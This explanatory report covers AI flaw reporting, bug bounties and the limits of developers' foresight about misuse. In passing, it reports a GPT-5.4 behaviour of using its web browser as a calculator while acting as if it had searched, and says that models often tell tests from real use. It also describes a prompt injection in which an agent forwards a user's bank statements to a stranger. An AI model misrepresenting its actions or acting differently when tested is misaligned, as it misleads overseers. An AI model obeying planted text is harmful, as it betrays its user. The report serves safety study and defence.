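# Why AI developers cannot foresee every misuse, and what public flaw reporting does about it

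## The practice of flaw reporting and the argument behind it

AI flaw reporting is the practice of telling an AI company, or another body that can act, about a way an AI system breaks a rule on safety or security. Most people who report flaws work outside the company, including academics, security specialists and ordinary users who notice something odd. Software firms have long invited such reports about their code, and many pay for them. AI developers began to do the same in the early 2020s, and by November 2026 OpenAI was offering up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

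### General-purpose models and their safeguards

Most of these reports concern general-purpose models, which are AI models that can do many kinds of tasks and have no single intended use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and other companies build the same models into search engines, coding tools and customer-service software. Misuse means using a model to cause harm or break the developer's rules. If a model gives wrong medical advice in reply to an honest question, it has failed, but nobody has misused it.

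A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse. The one closest to the model is the trained refusal, where the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as how to build a pipe bomb. A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It can cut off an answer about growing a dangerous pathogen even after the main model has begun to write it. Usage rules are the terms a customer accepts. A ban on impersonating election candidates stops nobody by itself, but it gives the company grounds to close an account. Monitoring detects patterns over time. One request to write a polite payment reminder from a bank looks harmless, but four hundred from the same account overnight suggest fraud.

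Companies combine these measures. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* covers 19 organisations that described their practices under an international scheme between February and April 2025. All of them reported using several layers, such as further training of the model, procedural controls and real-time monitoring. These are self-descriptions from organisations that chose to take part.

### The vocabulary

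After a survey of 12 existing reporting systems, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a shared form for reporting AI flaws and a set of definitions. Its broadest term, "flaw", covers any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. The policy may be explicit or implicit, so a problem can count as a flaw even if the company never wrote a rule against it. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet, whereas an incident is a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

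Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference they give is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". Security professionals usually have an adversary in mind, though, and use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw that someone could exploit.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. If one method works across many different forbidden requests, it is a universal jailbreak. In both cases the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is the victim: a third party plants text where the user's AI agent will read it, and the text makes the agent act against the user. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending mail or filling in forms, as well as answering questions.)

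A disclosure policy is a company's published rules on how outsiders may report flaws, with or without payment. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. Every programme has a scope, the list of systems and flaw types it accepts reports about, and someone has to triage the reports, or sort them by validity and urgency. Some companies add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, can pass the report to all of them.

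### One event under different rules

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to go through her inbox and list the bills due this month. One message from a stranger contains instructions written for the agent. The agent follows them and forwards her bank statements to the stranger.

The planted text is a prompt injection. The flaw is that the agent can follow a stranger's text as if it were an order from the user. That flaw existed before the message arrived, and at that stage a safety engineer would have called it a hazard and a security specialist would have called it a vulnerability. An incident occurs once the statements leave her account.

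If a researcher repeats the attack on a test account and it works one time in three, it is still a flaw under the FLARE-AI definitions, and the researcher can report it through the form. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers this sort of hijack only if the researcher can reproduce it at least half of the time, so this one would not qualify. The report might still earn a reward, because OpenAI considers some other flaws case by case and moves reports between its safety and security programmes, but the researcher cannot count on it.

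If the owner of the inbox, rather than a stranger, types the text that makes the agent write a scam letter, it is a jailbreak. It is still a flaw in the FLARE-AI sense, because the letter breaks the developer's rules. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but takes up certain kinds in private campaigns. Google (2023) likewise ruled out jailbreaks in a user's own session and pointed people to a separate channel for complaints about content. A flaw that is "out of scope" may therefore still be harmful. Often the term means that the report belongs to another team, or that the company does not want to pay for that type of finding.

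### From software security to AI

For one week in the summer of 2021, Twitter ran an early bug bounty for AI, inviting anyone to look for harms in the model that decided how to crop users' photographs. The company credited the security field as its inspiration (Twitter, 2021). Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had the idea at the hacker conference DEF CON about three years before the company acted on it, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

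The winning entry in Twitter's bias bounty challenge showed that the model tended to favour slimmer, younger, feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* states that it is "nearly impossible to foresee all potential problems" when building such systems. The organisers found grading hardest, because they needed a rubric concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to include harms that nobody had listed.

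Twitter also warned entrants that its existing security bounty would close any bias report as "Not Applicable", even if the same finding could win a prize in the contest. The contest is a limited precedent for general-purpose models because the cropping model did one narrow job and the flaws were biases, not misuse. Twitter had also begun to phase out automatic cropping in May, before the contest opened, so the episode provides little evidence about whether reports lead to repairs.

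Two years later the idea entered government policy. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The fourth concerns outside reporting. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies accept that their systems may still contain weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming" (testing in which people play the attacker). They promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, including unsafe behaviours, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

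The promise applied only to generative models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the models people were using that summer. OpenAI had opened its security bounty in April 2023, three months before the promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But when Google (2023) extended its bounty to AI-specific issues that October, it presented the change as part of carrying out the commitments.

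The G7, a group of seven large democracies together with the European Union, released a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). The second action in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* deals with vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release. It has the same list of bounties, contests and prizes, and adds ordinary users to the people who might report. Its wording is weaker, because the G7 governments only encourage organisations to consider such schemes, whereas the American signatories "commit to establishing" them.

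In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53% overall but 34.4% on third-party reporting, where eight companies scored zero.

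Wang and colleagues scored this commitment on two indicators: whether a company had established bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it had included AI systems in an existing bug bounty. The White House text joins the two with "or", so a company that did only one kept its promise but scored 50%. The 34.4% average across 16 companies equals 11 of a possible 32 points. Eight companies had no points, so each of the other eight had at least one. Half of the signatories had therefore visibly kept the commitment as written. The other half may have done something in private, because a zero means a lack of public documents, and the companies had not promised to publish any on this point.

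A good score is also weak evidence of what a programme covers. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the AI-safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the clause is so vague that a bounty which excludes many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment". The article cites as examples the bounties of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all excluded jailbreaks.

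### The argument in five claims

The White House clause goes straight from a premise (testing leaves weaknesses behind) to a remedy (reward outsiders for reporting them). Advocates of flaw reporting have filled in some of the steps between. Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies cannot fix flaws that researchers keep to themselves. They also argue that similar systems often share flaws, so a report kept between one finder and one developer leaves other firms exposed. They think thousands of independent researchers could help if companies gave them legal protection and somewhere to send their findings. In the longer paper behind that essay, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) judge that the infrastructure and norms for reporting AI flaws are far behind those of software security.

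Set out in full, the argument has five claims.

1. **Developers cannot fully foresee misuse.** However carefully a company tests a general-purpose model, people will find harmful uses that were not on its list at release.
2. **Outsiders find some of what developers miss.** They bring knowledge, languages, motives and sheer numbers that an in-house team lacks.
3. **Finders can and will report it.** They know where to send the report, the recipient accepts that type of flaw, and neither fear of a lawsuit nor the appeal of posting it online stops them.
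4. **Companies fix the flaws that people report.** Somebody at the company reads the report, reproduces the problem and changes the model or its safeguards.
5. **The fixes reduce harm.** After the change, fewer people suffer from misuse than would have done otherwise.

All five claims are needed to conclude that reporting channels and bounties reduce the harm from misuse that developers did not foresee. If claim 1 were false, a company could deal with every misuse by itself and would have little use for outside reports. Claims 2 to 5 cover the steps by which finding a flaw that the developer missed leads to someone being spared harm, and the conclusion fails if any step fails. For example, even an excellent repair team gains nothing from a finder who never reports the flaw.

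The claims can also be only partly true, and the shortfalls multiply. If, to use invented numbers, outsiders find half of the flaws a developer has missed, report half of those they find, and the company fixes half of those reported, only one missed flaw in eight gets fixed. The gain in safety is smaller still if an attacker can use one of the other seven instead.

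## Why developers cannot list every misuse in advance

The maker of a payroll program can list most of the ways to cheat with it because the program does only a few things. A general-purpose model does thousands of things, and its developer gives it to strangers. AI companies conclude that they cannot list every misuse before release, based on how such models work and a record of wrong guesses. The claim is also convenient for a company after something has gone wrong, so it matters exactly what the company could not have known.

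### What keeps the list incomplete

A general-purpose model accepts any text, so nobody can try every input. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The game's makers had trained the model further for role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. A reviewer who treated the product as a game would have missed most of what it could do.

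Even if a developer has tested a request, the model may answer it differently when it is reworded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a second model reworded harmful requests while keeping their meaning. The rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A model's refusal of one wording is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse another.

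Often the harm depends on the user's purpose, which the output doesn't reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

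This premise has exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the requester wants them for, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse such requests. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published two months later, objects to blanket statements on either side and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. Developers can list forbidden outputs when the output itself is harmful, but not when the harm depends on how someone uses it, as with a polite email.

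Developers also learn about some of a model's abilities only after training it. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that larger models improve predictably on average but not on particular tasks. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. This jump would surprise someone planning a model, but anyone with the finished model could discover the ability by testing it on addition.

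Their other experiment is better evidence. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend, a task nobody had thought to use such models for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing tool for scoring defendants. When the descriptions included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. These models are now old, but a developer still has to think of a task before it can test whether a model can do it.

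Even a list of misuses that was complete at release would soon become incomplete, because other companies connect the model to new tools and use it in new settings. A model that could only draft a message can send one once somebody links it to a mailbox. People who misuse models also respond to what the developer does. A scammer whose request fails will try another wording, another account or another company's model.

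### What OpenAI expected and what it saw

OpenAI began letting outside programmers build on GPT-3 in June 2020. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the misuse it found was much more varied than the misuse it had prepared for. The company had expected influence operations, meaning organised attempts to sway public opinion, and had built its rules and detection around risks such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. But it also stopped hundreds of actors who wanted to use GPT-3 for other purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

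OpenAI foresaw that people might use GPT-3 for influence operations, but it guessed the wrong method. It capped the length of the model's output because people in past operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk.

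The account has no figures for each kind of misuse, so the size of the gap is unknown. OpenAI also groups misuse it did not anticipate with misuse it anticipated but did not expect to be so common. It could almost certainly have foreseen medical spam, which was already common in email by 2005. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI focused on the wrong risks than that nobody could have foreseen the misuse.

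OpenAI has repeatedly acknowledged limits on what developers can foresee or prevent. Its *Best practices for deploying language models*, from June 2022, concedes that in some cases no amount of prevention can completely remove the potential for unintended harm. When OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March 2026, it gave as a reason that the ways to misuse AI evolve with the technology. That July, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that tests before release may not cover the full range of uses that could induce misbehaviour, and that developers can be left "surprised by safety failures" once a model is in use.

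### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a developer has thought of a particular failure and wants to know how common it is. It sends the model 10,000 requests picked at random from real use and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be well above zero.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

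(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At 0.03%, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. This is an upper bound, and 10,000 clean tests are also compatible with no failures at all. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

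Misuse breaks the multiplication's two assumptions, that each use is independent and that conditions stay fixed. Someone who finds a wording that works can keep using it and post it online, so one discovery can cause thousands of failures.

The 3/*n* rule also needs a random sample of real use, and developers seldom test on one. Williams and colleagues describe the usual test set as a mix of handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts and real prompts chosen for their difficulty. If a model gives ten thousand clean answers to difficult prompts, the 0.03% figure applies only to similar prompts, not to everything people will type. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests and 5.38% of the real conversations. If a model behaves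 better when it detects a test, a clean result is even weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

As a partial remedy, Williams and colleagues propose testing a new model on real conversations that users had with an older one. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, have the new model write the next answer, and use an automatic grader to count the bad answers. Because the test cases come from actual use, developers don't have to imagine how people might use the product.

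The researchers checked their predictions against what happened after release. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

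Replay cannot include a use that nobody has tried yet, or one that depends on a tool the old model lacked. The main study also left out traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models, which is where many new settings appear. And a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a replay of one million. (The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.)

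### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test by measuring how close each request comes to causing a failure. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a request it usually refuses might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this fraction the request's elicitation probability. Most requests have a tiny one, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. It is therefore useful to estimate how high the highest probability will be when the number of requests grows from a thousand to a hundred thousand.

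To answer it, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls in roughly a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line. The worst of *n* requests should score near the level that only one request in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives a predicted score of −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which they convert back into a probability.

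Here is an example with invented numbers and a line through two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst has one in 10,000. As the requests became ten times as rare, −ln *p* fell from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the line holds, it shrinks by 1.5 again with each further factor of ten. At 10,000 requests it is 6.1, so the worst request succeeds about once in 460 attempts. At 100,000 it is 4.1, or about once in 60. No request in the test looked dangerous, but the forecast is that 100,000 requests will include one that someone could get to work in an afternoon of repeated attempts.

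Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from the worst request among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for predicting the worst request, that share was 72%, and the forecast was too low about a third of the time. That margin is wide, but a developer whose test found no failures would otherwise have only the 3/*n* ceiling.

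The method assumes that the test requests resemble the later ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study misusers who adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, possibly because some type of prompt was too rare to appear in a small test but common enough to appear in a large deployment. The forecast would then reflect only the other prompts. They propose training the model itself until its worst failures become easier to forecast.

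Researchers are also finding ways to measure rare failures with fewer labelled answers. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled answers, while counting failures directly can take hundreds of thousands.

All these forecasts start with a failure that someone has already named. The method used by Jones and colleagues requires a rule that marks each answer as a hit or a miss, and a person has to decide what counts as a hit. A developer with an excellent forecast for nerve agents learns nothing from it about medical spam. These methods help developers estimate how often a known failure will happen, but they don't identify new failures.

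### Kind, method, timing and scale

A company may fail to foresee the kind of misuse, the method, the timing or the scale. If it never thought of that kind of misuse, it probably has no safeguard against it. It may have expected the kind but not the method. OpenAI, for example, capped the length of articles when it should have worried about short posts. A company may also know what people will do and how, but not when they will start, or it may expect a few cases a week and get thousands a day.

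The sexualised images that people made with Grok in the winter of 2025–26 show why the difference matters. Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI has built into the social network X. Around the new year, users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women to a bikini or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. According to a January report on SpaceDaily, Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics examined 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire", almost all of them women.

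This kind of misuse was to be expected. Vicens and Satter reported for Reuters in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* that apps that digitally undress people had existed for years. In August 2025, a coalition of consumer and privacy groups had asked US regulators to investigate xAI's image tool (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent Request for Investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, 2025).

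The groups also came close to predicting the method. At the time, the tool's "spicy" setting did not work on real photographs that users uploaded. The request by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) described this limit as a small choice that xAI could reverse at any moment, and said that reversing it would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". People eventually used a slightly different route, the chatbot on X rather than the separate app that the groups had tested. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) noted that the app had put some obstacles in the way of using real photos.

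Nobody outside xAI could have predicted the date, but xAI was better placed because it controlled what Grok would do with a real photograph. An exact forecast of the scale was probably impossible, but a large increase was reasonable to expect, because earlier tools had typically taken some effort or money, while Grok needed only one line of text under somebody's picture. The automatic public posting also made the harm worse in a way that a count of images doesn't measure. Bouchaud pointed out that it carries a higher risk of direct harassment than a private app.

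Warnings like this one look better in hindsight, because campaign groups issue many and people remember the ones that come true. A company cannot act on all of them, but this one would have been easy to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a model cannot detect whether the person in an intimate picture has consented, so the only way to refuse the abusive requests is to refuse all of them. Many developers accept losing the legitimate requests, although they would never accept a ban on writing emails. xAI announced a similar restriction in mid-January, saying it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

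Despite the block, Reuters still obtained such images in tests reported in early February, according to OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). Grok produced them even when users stated that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Those users did not disguise their requests, so a clever new method cannot explain why the requests worked.

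### Foresight as an excuse

The obvious objection to the developers' argument is that a company could use it to prepare badly, wait for the harm, and then point to its bounty for flaw reports. Dani Pinter of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation told Reuters that the Grok images were "entirely predictable and avoidable". In a letter described in State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*, 35 US state attorneys general blamed xAI's own product choices and marketing, including the "spicy" mode. Advertising a feature for risqué pictures makes it hard for a company to claim that it did not foresee the results.

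Companies may also have a reason not to look for misuses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a developer finds its model saying something dangerous, it can train the model to stop and avoid bad press. If it finds that the model is useful to hackers through requests that look innocent, it may have no fix, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers. In that case the developer is better off not finding out, and if it later says it did not foresee a misuse, that may be true because it avoided looking.

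The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. They don't have to predict every misuse, but they are responsible for what they could reasonably have expected, even if they never thought of it. By this standard, the use of AI to undress strangers in photographs was foreseeable by August 2025 at the latest, when fifteen organisations described it in writing.

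The standard is hard to apply to general-purpose models because its definition depends on an intended purpose, and these models have no single one. The duty to assess foreseeable misuse also covers only high-risk systems, which do not obviously include image chatbots, and the duty had not begun to apply when the Grok images appeared. The Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which it defines partly by reasonably foreseeable harm to the public.

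Vergnolle argues that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, should have helped prevent the scandal through its rules on systemic risk, and asks whether Europe needs more regulation or better enforcement. The EU's ban on "nudification" tools took effect only in December 2026, almost a year after the images spread. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by mid-October, The News International reported.

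Developers can argue that naming a type of misuse does not prevent it. Any company can put "fraud" on a list, but its staff still have to decide which of many polite payment reminders to block, and a broad rule affects honest users first. OpenAI also wrote in 2022 that two years of real use had taught it more about misuse than research alone could have. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents this as a general policy of "iterative deployment", in which the company learns how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one.

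The reply is convincing about methods of misuse but much less so about kinds of misuse. OpenAI admits that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it, and a company can write a policy before release. Learning from use also leaves people exposed to harm from early misusers. The kinds of misuse that caused trouble in the GPT-3 and Grok cases were familiar from elsewhere. These are only two cases, and a kind of misuse nobody has seen may yet appear. But they suggest a narrower claim than developers usually make: a careful company can name many kinds of misuse in advance, but it cannot list the methods or say how often people will use them.

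### Measures that need less foresight

A developer can limit the damage from misuse it has not thought of, for example by releasing a model in stages. GPT-3 began as a private test with a small number of users, and OpenAI tried out long-form writing with a few customers before deciding whether to allow it more widely. If something goes wrong at that stage, it affects fewer people. But a small group may not reveal rare misuse. If the first users make 10,000 requests and nothing bad happens, the 3/*n* ceiling on the rate of misuse is still 0.03%. The users a company picks are also probably better behaved than those who arrive later.

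A company can also use verified access, which means checking who someone is before switching on a risky capability. A laboratory might get detailed help with virology that an anonymous account does not. Judging a person can be easier than guessing every wording a malicious user might try, but the company can still judge wrongly, and someone can steal an approved account. The checks also shut out honest people who have no institution to vouch for them, including some independent researchers who might have reported a flaw. OpenAI used a mild version in its early days, with a waiting list and a review of what each customer planned to build. It dropped the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect misuse.

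The bluntest way to prevent misuse is to withhold the capability. OpenAI at first did not release GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it was concerned about malicious uses. A company can also withhold a single function, such as editing photographs of real people to show them in underwear. It can do this without knowing who would misuse the function, or how, or when, but it must know that the function exists and is dangerous. For some abilities, nobody discovers this until a user asks. Honest users also lose the function. That loss matters little for fake bikini pictures but much more for help with biology or computer security, where the same answer can serve an attacker or someone trying to stop one.

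## Who discovers misuse that developers did not expect

If a developer can predict many kinds of misuse but not the methods, someone has to notice the methods once people are using the model. The argument for flaw reporting depends on outsiders noticing some of what the developer misses. But the developer has a large advantage because it holds users' conversations with the model. An outsider usually sees only their own conversations, or what came out of someone else's, such as a scam message or a fake news site.

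Five groups of people are in a position to discover misuse, and they work from different evidence.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Conversations and account records across the whole service | What people do with the output elsewhere, or with other companies' models |
| Invited experts | Models before release, sometimes with inside information | How the public will use the model, or anything outside the task they were given |
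| Independent researchers | Any public product, including rival models side by side | Other people's conversations and the workings of the safeguards |
| Ordinary users | Everyday use over months, in their own language and line of work | Whether the same thing is happening to anyone else |
| Journalists and victims | The harm itself, and sometimes the people behind it | Which model was involved, or whether one was |

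### What developers find in their own records

Anthropic and OpenAI both employ investigators who look for misuse and publish some of what they find. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains how staff first noticed many of the cases, including nine influence operations. Anthropic found seven of these operations through its own detection systems and investigations, and the other two through tips.

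A tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russia's Wagner Group, led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who was using Claude to write pro-Russian news for a local radio station. The broadcasts passed for the work of Central African journalists. The operator also had Claude score the station's staff on their articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Any developer would expect attempts to use a model for propaganda, but probably would not foresee its use to manage a propaganda outlet's staff.

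The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform. Anthropic then found an account producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans.

Anthropic's own investigators found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic could see the software while the group was still writing it, whereas governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover such programmes by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources.

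Anthropic describes software for conventional weapons as a category of misuse that has emerged since its previous threat report, in November 2025. But its usage policy already prohibited weapons development, so the company had foreseen this kind of misuse, even if it had not foreseen who would attempt it or how.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two operations, apparently from China, that the company detected with help from its own tools. The operators seem to have used AI for surveillance and anti-American content. They also used, or tried to use, another American lab's models, which OpenAI could not monitor.

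OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same name warns that misusers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each developer then sees only part of the work, and that part may look harmless.

Developers also cannot directly observe an operation once it leaves their service. Anthropic relies on public reporting and data from other platforms to learn what happened to propaganda after it was published. It banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. Even when a developer has the records, it may not act on them in time. In one of three linked Chinese surveillance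 cases, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

Anthropic chose these nine cases because they were notable or novel, and nobody can count the operations that both the company and its informants missed. So the seven-out-of-nine figure doesn't show that developers catch most misuse by themselves.

### Searching conversations without a list

A classifier trained to recognise malware won't find kinds of misuse that it wasn't trained on. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to look for patterns nobody has specified beforehand.

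Clio first has a model summarise each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for summaries that have similar meanings. It uses these numbers to group similar summaries into clusters. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description, so nobody needs to name the clusters in advance. Finally, Clio arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings so that an analyst can browse them for anything odd.

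To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

One cluster found by Clio contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they exposed a spam network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because its staff thought they could not anticipate every risk.

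Clio can also reveal gaps in other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters of conversations that a model rated as worrying but that Anthropic's classifiers seldom flagged. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful.

Clio's discoveries are useful, but like OpenAI's with GPT-3, they are unexpected patterns within familiar kinds of misuse, in this case spam and explicit content. Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so it does not help detect a single person trying to do something catastrophic. It also cannot establish what a user intends, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it cannot prove that a type of misuse is absent.

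Searching conversations for misuse reduces users' privacy. In ordinary use, Clio's models leave out personal details, the system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts, which they need to do to ban a spammer, for example. Even the ordinary protections have no formal guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

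### What outsiders add

Longpre and colleagues give three reasons for people outside the company to look for misuse too: more kinds of expertise, independence and scale. A fraud investigator may recognise the start of a scam in a chat that seems friendly to an engineer. A researcher who has no contract with the company can investigate a problem it would rather not examine. Outsiders also far outnumber any company's own testers.

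Developers can hire a fraud investigator and use other models to try thousands of variations on a request, but independence is harder to obtain. Longpre and Appel place evaluators on a spectrum from a company's own staff, through contractors, to people with no contractual relationship to it. An invited expert may know far more about the model than an independent researcher does, but the company has usually chosen the expert, the subject and the deadline.

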